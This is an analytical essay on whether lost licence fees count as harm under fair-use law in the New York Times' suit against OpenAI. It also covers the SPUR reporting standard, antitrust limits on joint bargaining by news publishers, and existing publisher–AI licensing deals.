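In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), the Second Circuit held that it was not fair use for a Texaco scientist to photocopy eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* and keep them in his files. The oil company employed 400 to 500 research scientists, many of whom photocopied journal articles, but the two sides agreed to focus the case on just one.

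The publishers had little proof that Texaco would otherwise have bought many more subscriptions. Their better evidence was that Texaco could have paid for its copies through the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold companies permission to photocopy articles from many publishers and passed the fees on to them. The court counted the unpaid fees as harm.

The judges in the majority knew that this could become circular, so they counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". They added that copying without payment is less fair when the copier has an easy way to pay than when there is none. Judge Dennis Jacobs, who dissented, thought the reasoning was still circular. He argued that a market for photocopying licences would not fully form until courts ruled that companies needed them, so the court shouldn't use the market to justify that ruling.

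Both opinions would fit the OpenAI case quite well if "training" replaced "photocopying". But Texaco's scientist copied articles to read them, which is what the publishers sold them for, so the court did not have to decide whether lost fees count when the copier has a substantially new purpose.

### Lost fees when the use is transformative

The Second Circuit considered whether lost licence fees count as harm in Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006). Dorling Kindersley wanted to reproduce concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, failed to agree a fee with their owner, and printed them anyway at a reduced size. The court held that this was fair use because the book used the posters as a historical record. It did not count the lost fee as harm, because the owner had no right to a fee in what the court called a "transformative market".

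The court also held that a copyright owner can't take over such a market just by selling licences in it, and that a publisher that was willing to pay for a licence can still rely on fair use. Under that reasoning, if training is transformative, the Times's deal with Amazon doesn't oblige OpenAI to pay for it, and neither do the licences OpenAI has signed with other publishers.

In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), the authors argued that Google had deprived them of a market for licensing their books for search. The court rejected this because an author's copyright doesn't include an exclusive right to supply information about the book. Pierre Leval, who had ruled for the publishers as the trial judge in Texaco, wrote the opinion. The two rulings are consistent because a photocopied article replaces another copy of the article, whereas a searchable index doesn't replace the book.

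Fox News v. TVEyes (2018) can also help the Times. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let paying clients search them by keyword and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit found the service somewhat transformative but still ruled for Fox, because clients were clearly willing to pay for such clips and TVEyes had taken revenue that Fox might have earned by licensing them. Lost fees can therefore still count as harm when a use has a new purpose, especially when the product delivers the owner's material to the customer.

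This matters more for grounding than for training. An assistant that fetches the ferry story and closely follows its wording resembles TVEyes, while one that takes only the number of falsified inspections is closer to Google's search tool. OpenAI says ChatGPT's web browsing works the second way.

On training, the licensing question therefore depends heavily on the first factor, the purpose of the copying. If Stein finds training highly transformative, he can follow Bill Graham and disregard the missing fees. If he finds that it mostly serves the publishers' own purpose, under Texaco those fees are powerful evidence of harm, and the defendants would have to prove there was none while other companies were paying. An order from Stein's court, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, slightly favours the defendants' framing. *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (2025) quotes the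 Google decision's version of the fourth factor, which concerns whether the copy offers buyers "a competing substitute" for the original. But the court was ruling on objections to earlier orders and did not decide whether training was fair.

### The 2025 rulings on AI training

The judges in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta both refused to count lost licence fees for AI training as harm. In Bartz, William Alsup held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to a market for licensing their works for that purpose. In Kadrey, Vince Chhabria called it "irrelevant" whether such a market existed or was likely to develop, because the authors had no legal right to monopolise it.

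The two judges' agreement on licensing is more persuasive because they disagreed sharply about market dilution, the theory that a flood of AI-written text can harm the market for the originals. Chhabria expected AI developers to end up paying in most cases, because he thought dilution would often defeat their fair use defence. He thought a market for training licences would result from liability and couldn't be used to prove it. That reasoning seems right, and it means the publishers may do more to create a licensing market by arguing dilution than by arguing lost licence fees.

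A third judge, Stephanos Bibas, had already taken the opposite view in February 2025, when he ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up. Ross had wanted to train its search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters refused a licence, and Ross obtained material derived from the headnotes through another company, LegalEase. Bibas found that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). It didn't matter to him whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train a tool of its own.

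### The Copyright Office report

The US Copyright Office took a position closer to Texaco in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. It concluded that unlicensed training should count against the copier under the fourth factor where licences are available or feasible. If licensing is impractical, the factor may favour fair use because there is no working market to harm.

Under this approach, the answer could vary by type of text, because a newspaper that owns millions of articles can license them in one contract, but negotiating with every person who ever posted on an internet forum would be impractical. The Office also thought grounding was less likely to be transformative when an AI system summarises the news articles it retrieves.

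The report helps the Times, but Stein doesn't have to follow it. The US Department of Justice told him that the views of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, don't warrant deference, and noted that she was challenging her removal from the post. The department was discussing her apparent support for the market dilution theory, not the licensing passage, but its reasoning would apply to both because it relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' general duty to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

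### The first appeal

Ross appealed, and on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) reports that Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel. The decision was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, and it came 25 days after the parties in the OpenAI case filed their motions.

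Rights holders were pleased. Madigan (2026) gave the Copyright Alliance's view in the title *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the panel called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing research platform, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross's tool also didn't generate text, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than ChatGPT competes with a newspaper. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out these differences before the hearing, along with the low creativity of the headnotes.

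According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters claimed on appeal that it suffered harm to both Westlaw subscriptions and an emerging market for training data. The harm to subscriptions would be enough to support the result. An appeals court can also uphold a judgment without adopting every reason the trial judge gave, so the outcome alone is weak evidence that lost training fees count as harm by themselves.

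Stein must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, and Axios reports that the Times has urged him to rely on those two courts instead of the California rulings. He isn't bound by the Third Circuit or the trial judges in Bartz, Kadrey and Ross. Relying on the binding precedents only partly helps the Times on licensing, because the Second Circuit's include Bill Graham and its Google decision as well as Texaco and TVEyes. The Supreme Court also warned about circularity in 2021, in Google v. Oracle.

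### OpenAI's brief and the book authors' motion

OpenAI makes its fullest argument about licences in its September brief against the book authors. Its brief against the news publishers refers Stein to that document for the main principles of fair use, so the argument matters to the Times too. OpenAI (2026) calls the authors' theory of lost licence fees "not legally cognizable", meaning a court can't count the loss even if it happened. It relies on the circularity objection, the two California rulings and Bill Graham.

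OpenAI also argues that there was no "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" market for the authors' books as training data. Much of the evidence is redacted, but OpenAI compares the authors to a photographer who had never licensed her pictures for use in other art, and to a lawyer whose court filings nobody had ever offered to license. It adds that models train on hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words, so any one book is a tiny part of the data and negotiating for it would cost far more than it was worth.

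Those practical objections are weaker against the Times, which has sold a training licence and can offer its whole archive in one contract. If, as a guess, its six million articles average 700 words, they contain about 4.2 billion words. That is roughly 0.04% of a 10-trillion-word training set, or 0.8% of a 500-billion-word one. Neither share makes the Times essential, but either is large enough to justify a negotiation. However, OpenAI's legal objection is the same for books and news, and if Stein accepts it, he need not consider the practical ones.

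The authors filed their own motion at the same time. *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (Nelson, 2026) counts more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between content owners and AI companies. OpenAI and Microsoft have signed such agreements. The authors also point out that the Copyright Clearance Center, whose licences decided the fourth factor in Texaco, now offers material for AI use. They argue that OpenAI, like Texaco, could have used existing licensing schemes.

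The number of deals shows that AI companies pay for content, but not which uses they pay for. Some of the 120 licences may cover only displaying content in answers or access to a live feed, and those would be weak evidence of a market for training licences. The paper also puts AI companies' spending on books at well over $1 billion, but that total includes compensation for past use. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books was $1.5 billion, so if the total includes it, the figure is little guide to what companies pay voluntarily.

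OpenAI expected this evidence. It said in a footnote that its own partnerships and those of other companies do not and cannot change the analysis, and promised to address the point later. The *Bill Graham* decision supports OpenAI's position to the extent that training is transformative.

### What the news publishers and the government say

The news publishers say the defendants must disprove harm to potential markets as well as existing ones. PPC Land reports that the publishers' evidence describes a licensing market that other AI developers have already entered.

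Publishers also point to what would happen if every AI company used their work without paying. Kint (2026), in *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Every AI company benefits if news organisations survive, but each would prefer to take their work for nothing and let the others pay. Kint runs Digital Content Next, a trade body to which the Times belongs.

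Suppose ten AI companies would each pay the Times $20 million a year. If one stopped paying, the Times would lose a tenth of that income and could operate much as before. If all ten stopped, it would lose $200 million a year. Courts consider widespread copying under the fourth fair use factor, so OpenAI can't rely only on the argument that its own fee would have mattered little.

This answers the claim that the loss is too small, but not the circularity objection. If one missing fee doesn't count as harm under the law, ten don't either. OpenAI makes much the same point in the book cases. The publishers have a good policy argument for making AI companies pay, though it may be better suited to Congress than to a trial judge.

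The Justice Department opposes compulsory fees for training but takes no position on whether a general licensing system would be practical. It also mentions that the president has encouraged Congress to consider frameworks for licensing or collective rights, without deciding when a licence should be required.

The department notes in a footnote that publishers have sold AI companies special access to live, paywalled and proprietary material, and could go on doing so even if training were fair use. An AI company may therefore sign a licence to get a reliable feed, so signing one doesn't show that it thought it needed permission to train.

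### What the Amazon licence proves

The Times' deal with Amazon is good evidence that someone will pay for its work, but it doesn't show the price of training alone. The reported fee covers training, display in answers and presumably convenient access to the text. If Amazon mainly wanted fresh news for Alexa, training may account for almost none of the fee. A separate price for training in the contract would help the Times considerably, but neither company has said there is one.

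The date of the Amazon deal is another weakness. Amazon signed in May 2025, but according to OpenAI, the models in the lawsuit run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, all of which it had released by the end of July 2024. The Times can answer that Texaco covers markets that are "likely to be developed", and that a later sale is evidence that one was likely. But the Times had been suing OpenAI for 17 months when Amazon signed, and Amazon may have paid partly to avoid being sued too.

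Earlier deals are stronger evidence as far as timing goes. The Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI in July 2023, before the Times had sued anyone over AI. The Times was licensing articles for language research before OpenAI existed, through the Annotated Corpus that OpenAI later obtained. That licence ruled out commercial use, so it doesn't show that a commercial market existed, but it does suggest that the Times believed it could control and license text for training language software.

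The Amazon deal may also cover different material from the lawsuit. Most of the Times articles in the lawsuit are decades old, and neither company has said publicly whether Amazon gets the whole archive. A buyer might pay well for new investigative reporting but very little for old items such as 1950s wedding notices.

Altogether, the deal is fairly strong evidence against OpenAI's claim that licensing is impractical, and weak evidence that OpenAI needed a licence.

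### What SPUR adds

SPUR published its finished standard four weeks after the parties filed their motions, and no AI developer had committed to using it. The standard is therefore unlikely to influence Stein's ruling much, though it could matter at a trial, on appeal or in the Times' separate case against Perplexity.

SPUR might eventually help publishers make the argument that succeeded in Texaco, where the court treated unpaid copying as less fair when paying was easy. Common usage reports would make it easier to charge for grounding, because both sides could work from the same count. But the Copyright Clearance Center, which made paying easy in Texaco, sold permission and collected the money. SPUR does neither, so an AI company that wanted to pay every member would still have to negotiate with each one or find an intermediary.

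The standard is much weaker evidence of a market in training licences. OpenAI could even point out that publishers left training out when they designed a common system for tracking AI use. That would be slightly unfair, because training is harder to trace, but a judge will find few signs of a mature market in SPUR's work.

The Times may have joined SPUR partly to strengthen its legal position, but this is only an inference. Its statement on joining doesn't mention the lawsuits, and no public document shows such a motive. The timing also makes this motive less likely, at least for the present motions. The Times joined in October, while a publisher trying to create evidence for September's motions would have had good reason to join in June.

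### Four possible outcomes

Stein could rule differently on training and grounding, which would affect prices. As an invented example, suppose a buyer values permission to train on Times articles at $8 million a year, permission to use them in answers at $9 million, and a live feed with paywalled text at $5 million. If it needed both permissions, it would pay at most $22 million a year for all three. A final ruling that a use is fair would make permission for that use worth nothing.

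The feed would still have value in every case. Even if a court ruled that both uses are fair, the Times could sell access, though for much less. PPC Land therefore goes slightly too far in suggesting that such a ruling would remove the bargaining position behind every AI licence the Times negotiates.

The decision may not settle everything, because the publishers are seeking judgment on grounding only against Microsoft for now, Stein could leave some questions to a jury, and the losing side would almost certainly appeal. SPUR's interests also differ somewhat from the Times'. If training is fair use and grounding isn't, as the Wikimedia Foundation thinks likely, the Times would lose its largest claim, but AI companies would have a strong reason to count the uses that SPUR's standard covers.

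| Ruling | The Times' lawsuit | Most the buyer would pay each year | AI companies' reasons to adopt SPUR's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither training nor grounding is fair | The Times wins its main claims, and the dispute moves to damages | $22 million, for both permissions and the feed | Strong for grounding, because publishers could demand reports in return for permission |
| Training is not fair, but grounding is | The Times wins its largest claim but loses most of its case over fetched articles | $13 million, for training and the feed | Weak, because companies could use any page they can reach without reporting it |
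| Training is fair, but grounding is not | The Times loses its largest claim and keeps a smaller case over fetched articles | $14 million, for answers and the feed | Strong, because companies would need permission for the use that the standard measures |
| Both are fair | The Times keeps only narrower claims, such as those over copied passages in answers | $5 million, for the feed alone | Weak, except where a contract for live or paywalled text requires reports |

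## How far rival publishers may act together

If the courts ruled that AI companies need permission, every publisher would be in a stronger position, but each would still have to negotiate alone with some of the richest companies in the world. Publishers could get better terms by bargaining as a group. SPUR doesn't do this, probably in large part because competition law makes it dangerous.

### What SPUR leaves to its members

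In its FAQ, SPUR says it is "not a collective licensing organisation" and that its members "retain full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". Stanciuc reported the same position from SPUR's website when the Times joined. SPUR doesn't give its reasons. Besides the legal risk, it would have struggled to recruit publishers with existing AI contracts if they had to hand those contracts over to join.

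The rule leaves the Times free to sue, set its own prices and refuse buyers. It used that freedom three weeks after joining, when it and three other newspapers sued Brave Software, which makes a web browser and search engine. They allege that Brave scrapes news and sells it to AI companies, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026). The Times can also hold out for more than Amazon pays now, even if other SPUR members accept less.

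### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat price-fixing between rivals, and some joint refusals to deal, as illegal "per se", which means the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition and the defendants can't excuse it by showing that the prices were reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by their actual effects on competition. They usually apply this more lenient test to technical standards because a common format can cut costs and help products work together.

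BISG, an American book-trade group whose members include competing publishers, warns them that acting together unlawfully can bring injunctions, triple damages, heavy fines and prison.

A good cause does not excuse price-fixing. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition. An antitrust expert cites the case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which is about AI companies cooperating on safety, but the same rule applies to publishers. They couldn't justify a price floor by arguing that democracy needs journalism or that OpenAI is much bigger than they are.

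Newspapers have no general exemption either. The Supreme Court established this in 1945, when it ruled against the Associated Press, now a founding member of SPUR, in Associated Press v. United States. The agency was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws barred members from selling news to outsiders and let them make it harder for direct competitors to join. The agency argued that the First Amendment protected it. The Court held that the Constitution guarantees freedom to publish, but not freedom "to combine to keep others from publishing."

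The ruling concerned the rules that shut competitors out and left newspapers free to gather news together, so SPUR is safer if any genuine news publisher can join. In March, CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026) asked whether SPUR should admit The Washington Post or CBS News, whose owners have large interests in AI. The article, written by a non-executive director of Guardian Media Group, suggested that SPUR might need to distinguish publishers committed to journalism from those aligned with "techno-authoritarianism". This would be poor legal advice. Membership is open to any organisation whose main activity is creating original journalism, and SPUR would be wise to keep it that way.

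American courts generally protect joint lobbying and genuine lawsuits from antitrust claims, even when the participants hope to gain commercially. Rival publishers can therefore sue OpenAI together or ask Congress to ban stealth bots with little antitrust risk.

### The bargaining bill that failed

American publishers spent years asking Congress for permission to bargain jointly. The 2021 version of the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let them negotiate collectively with the largest online platforms, or collectively withhold their content, for four years without breaking antitrust law. Its main targets were Google and Facebook. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved revised versions in 2022 and 2023, but neither became law.

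The bill's supporters wanted an exemption because they thought joint bargaining was too risky without one, and that risk remains. The revised bill would not have directly helped the Times, which has several thousand full-time employees, because it excluded newspaper publishers with 1,500 or more.

### Three invented agreements

Suppose SPUR's members considered three agreements. In the first, they would recommend a common format for AI companies' usage reports. In the second, SPUR would recommend a minimum price of half a cent each time an AI system grounds an answer in an article. In the third, members would promise not to license their content to any AI company that refused to use the reporting format.

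The shared format is the safest and is close to what SPUR does. It leaves each publisher free to set its price and choose its customers, and a buyer can serve many publishers with one reporting system. Members could misuse the records if they saw one another's sales, but under SPUR's delivery rules each publisher sees only its own.

European and British guidance supports this view. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no competition problem if all competitors in the affected market can help write it, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is on fair terms. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published similar guidance that year. SPUR published a draft for comment and obliges no one to use the result. Participation is the least certain condition, because publishers run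 SPUR and AI companies have been offered only seats on an advisory board. Failing that condition wouldn't automatically make the standard unlawful, but a regulator would look more closely at its effects.

US law gives less certainty. A 2004 federal statute requires courts to apply the rule of reason to standards bodies whose procedures are open and balance the interests involved. A body that publishers control might not qualify, but courts would probably still apply that rule under ordinary case law.

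Rivals can face antitrust action over an agreement even if they call it a standard. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of conspiring with three other advertising agencies to adopt common "brand safety" standards, which defined content that no advertiser should support. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026) explains that the agencies had previously competed by offering different approaches. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled without admitting liability and accepted five years of outside monitoring. SPUR's format only records how an AI company uses content, whereas the agencies' standards affected which publishers received advertising money.

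The minimum price is legally much riskier, even as a recommendation. Suppose the *Port Ansel Courier* would have accepted 0.2 cents per use. For 10 million uses, the AI company would pay $20,000. If every publisher followed the recommendation and held out for half a cent, the company would pay $50,000. It would pay more because the publishers had stopped undercutting one another, and the law forbids them to arrange that.

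In Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar (1975), the Supreme Court condemned a minimum fee schedule for lawyers, although it noted that a purely advisory schedule would raise a different question. SPUR could try to rely on that distinction, but if members treated a recommended price as a minimum, a court could infer an agreement to fix prices. European law is stricter. In a 1972 case about Dutch cement dealers, the European Court of Justice held that even target prices restrict competition, because they help each seller predict what the others will charge. Small publishers that need a price guide would be safer using an outside firm's survey that published only old, pooled figures.

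The refusal pact would turn a voluntary standard into a joint boycott, though it sounds more reasonable than a price floor because members would only be insisting on proper accounts. The closest American precedent is Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961). A gas industry association tested burners and gave some a seal of approval, and utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for burners without it. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could sue over this, and that its claim could not be dismissed just because the harm fell on a single small business.

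Saying that they were punishing theft wouldn't help publishers either. In Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that even if the copying was unlawful, the designers couldn't organise their own boycott to stop it.

Courts have since become more willing to examine the effects of a joint refusal before condemning it. In 1985 the Supreme Court said that automatic illegality was appropriate when the group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. AI companies could argue that SPUR's members together control much of the world's best journalism. In its lawsuit, the Times is also telling Judge Stein that ChatGPT competes with its journalism, and OpenAI could quote that argument to show that the publishers were boycotting a competitor.

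European and British regulators would probably object as well. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a trade association that, as part of a plan to exclude competitors, sets a standard and presses others not to sell products that don't meet it. In such a case, the Commission needn't prove actual harm.

Publishers can legally reach much the same result if each decides separately. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, changed its robots.txt files to refuse all bots by default and approved just over 60. Everything-PR reports that Dow Jones wants AI companies to negotiate with it directly. The Times could likewise refuse to license anyone who won't send usage records, and the Guardian could notice and do the same. SPUR can offer a model contract clause, provided members are free to ignore it. David Buttle predicts that AI companies unwilling to share data will lose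 access to the best content. That would be legal if each publisher decided independently to withhold its content, but not if they agreed to do so in a SPUR meeting.

### Regulators and SPUR

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had complained about SPUR to a competition authority or that a regulator had commented on it. This doesn't mean regulators approve of it, since SPUR is less than a year old and no large AI developer has had to accept its terms.

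US publishers also have no current official guidelines to follow. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and suggested joint licensing and conditional dealing with competitors as possible topics. In *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, the law firm Wiley wrote that comments on standard-setting by trade associations might also be influential. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had not publicly issued new ones by early December.

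SPUR could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned activity. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended that AI companies seek such letters. A favourable letter would reassure cautious publishers, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

STM (2024), the trade body for scientific and medical publishers, warns in its competition policy that the appearance of improper behaviour can be enough to start legal proceedings. Much of the FTC's evidence against the advertising agencies came from ordinary emails and presentations, including talk of a forum to "collaborate not compete". SPUR's members should therefore be careful with Press Gazette's nickname for them, the "Nato for news", because Nato's members promise to defend one another.

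### Members with OpenAI deals

Four prominent SPUR members have made deals with OpenAI, which the Times is suing. Most of the contracts are private, so it is hard to tell which are still in force.

The clearest case is the Associated Press, whose 2023 agreement with OpenAI allowed training for two years, according to Roth's *OpenAI will use Associated Press news stories to train its models*. *OpenAI Licenses News Archives* describes the Financial Times' deal as covering both training and answers, and Everything-PR puts its price at $5 million to $10 million a year. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* dates The Atlantic's deal to 29 May 2024. The Guardian's deal is the most recent of the four.

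| SPUR member | Deal with OpenAI | Reported use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | July 2023, for two years | Training | The original term has ended, and there is no clear public record of a renewal |
| Financial Times | April 2024, length not public | Training and answers | No public sign that it has ended |
| The Atlantic | May 2024, several years | Use by OpenAI's models, with few details public | No public sign that it has ended |
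| The Guardian | February 2025, length not public | Credited summaries and extracts in ChatGPT | No public sign that it has ended |

In September, The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, was still discussing what its deal had and hadn't delivered, on Channels with Peter Kafka's *The Atlantic's CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, so the deal was probably in force then. OpenAI renews some contracts. Future (2026), a magazine and website publisher, announced on 3 December that its content would stay in ChatGPT.

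The Associated Press, meanwhile, signed a deal with Google in January 2025. According to an unconfirmed report that Everything-PR cites, it also agreed in November 2026 to supply Anthropic with live election results. If the report is right, that would be Anthropic's first deal with a news publisher.

Like The Atlantic, the Guardian is suing Cohere, according to Press Gazette. These members differ from the Times mainly in having income from OpenAI to protect.

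Rival publishers would all benefit from accurate usage records, and they can also agree on auditing methods, defences against scrapers and laws to identify bots. They can do this even if they disagree about whether to treat OpenAI as an infringer or a customer.

SPUR's members are more likely to disagree about confrontation. If they adopted the refusal pact and OpenAI still wouldn't use the format, the Financial Times and the Guardian might have to give up their OpenAI income when their contracts ended, while the Times has no such income to lose. The lawsuit that the Times and the other plaintiffs are paying for could still help the licensed publishers, because a win would raise the price they could ask at renewal.

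The Associated Press has a further interest because other publishers print its stories. If an assistant reads an AP story on a local newspaper's website, a record that identifies only the web address may credit the newspaper instead of AP. SPUR's members may need to negotiate who gets the record and any payment attached to it.

### What large publishers' deals mean for small ones

Small publishers have reason to fear that AI companies will sign deals only with large publishers. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive who advises Mediahuis, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher.

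More recent deals don't fit that pattern well. Everything-PR lists OpenAI agreements with two Indian newspaper groups in September and two French groups in November, although OpenAI already had a deal with Le Monde. OpenAI also signed Village Media, a Canadian local news publisher. Smaller publishers can get deals, but apparently on much more modest terms. The Indian deals are reportedly worth about $3 million and $5 million a year, compared with an average of $50 million a year for News Corp. The Village Media deal includes funding, software credits and technical help, with no published cash figure.

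A large publisher's licence can also reduce what small publishers' articles are worth to an AI company. Suppose the company would pay $10 million a year to answer questions about one region's news. A big daily's articles could answer 80% of the questions, while 40 local papers together could answer all of them. Before any deal, the local papers' coverage is worth up to $10 million. Once the company has licensed the daily, they add only the other 20% of answers, worth up to $2 million, or an average of $50,000 per paper. If two of them cover the same town, the company can license whichever charges less.

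The effect is weaker for exclusive stories. If only the *Courier* knows that the ferry operator has suspended two routes, a licence from the Times is no substitute for one from the *Courier*. Small publishers also learn from large deals that AI companies will pay, and sometimes roughly how much. Overall, though, separate deals probably weaken small publishers where their coverage overlaps with a national title's. Small publishers don't have much power inside SPUR either, since the founding members run its board.

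### Licensing as a group

Unlike SPUR, the RSL Collective plans to offer a blanket licence. This would let an AI company use all its members' content for one price, as the Reuters Institute explains. Publishers could withdraw particular content or refuse particular licences, but the collective would handle the negotiations. In mid-2026 its members were still reviewing the licensing plan, which was not yet active.

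Setting one price for rival publishers' work looks like the price-fixing that section 1 forbids. The collective's best defence is Broadcast Music v. CBS (1979), in which CBS challenged the blanket licences, covering millions of songs, that two music licensing bodies sold to broadcasters. The Supreme Court held that the licences were not automatically illegal, because separate deals with thousands of songwriters would have been very expensive and no single songwriter could sell immediate access to the whole catalogue. It sent the case back for judgment under the rule of reason, and the licence was upheld, partly because CBS could still have bought rights directly from songwriters.

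That reasoning fits small publishers well, since no AI company wants to negotiate with thousands of local news sites. It fits the Times less well, because AI companies regularly negotiate with large publishers. A collective that included many large publishers would be safer if members could also sell separately, as SPUR's can. The music bodies also operated under court orders that limited their power and let a judge settle fee disputes. The RSL Collective has no such orders, so a court might not treat it the same way.

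The News/Media Alliance, an affiliate member of SPUR, agreed a narrower scheme in March with Bria, an AI company that serves businesses. About 2,200 publishers can opt in, and those that do will share half the revenue according to how often Bria's customers use their work. The deal isn't exclusive, which reduces the competition risk, and it gives small publishers a contract without separate negotiations. But Bria is a much smaller buyer than OpenAI or Google.

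Collective bargaining has gone furthest in Denmark, where almost the entire news industry negotiates through one body, the DPCMO. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets in their results. But by 2026 it had no deal with OpenAI, and because Danish publishers had stayed together, none had its own deal either. Karen Rønde, the DPCMO's chief executive, said that OpenAI did not dispute training on Danish journalism but would not pay for it. OpenAI also declined mediation. Like the Times two years earlier, the DPCMO had failed to get OpenAI to pay through negotiation, and in February it announced that it was suing.
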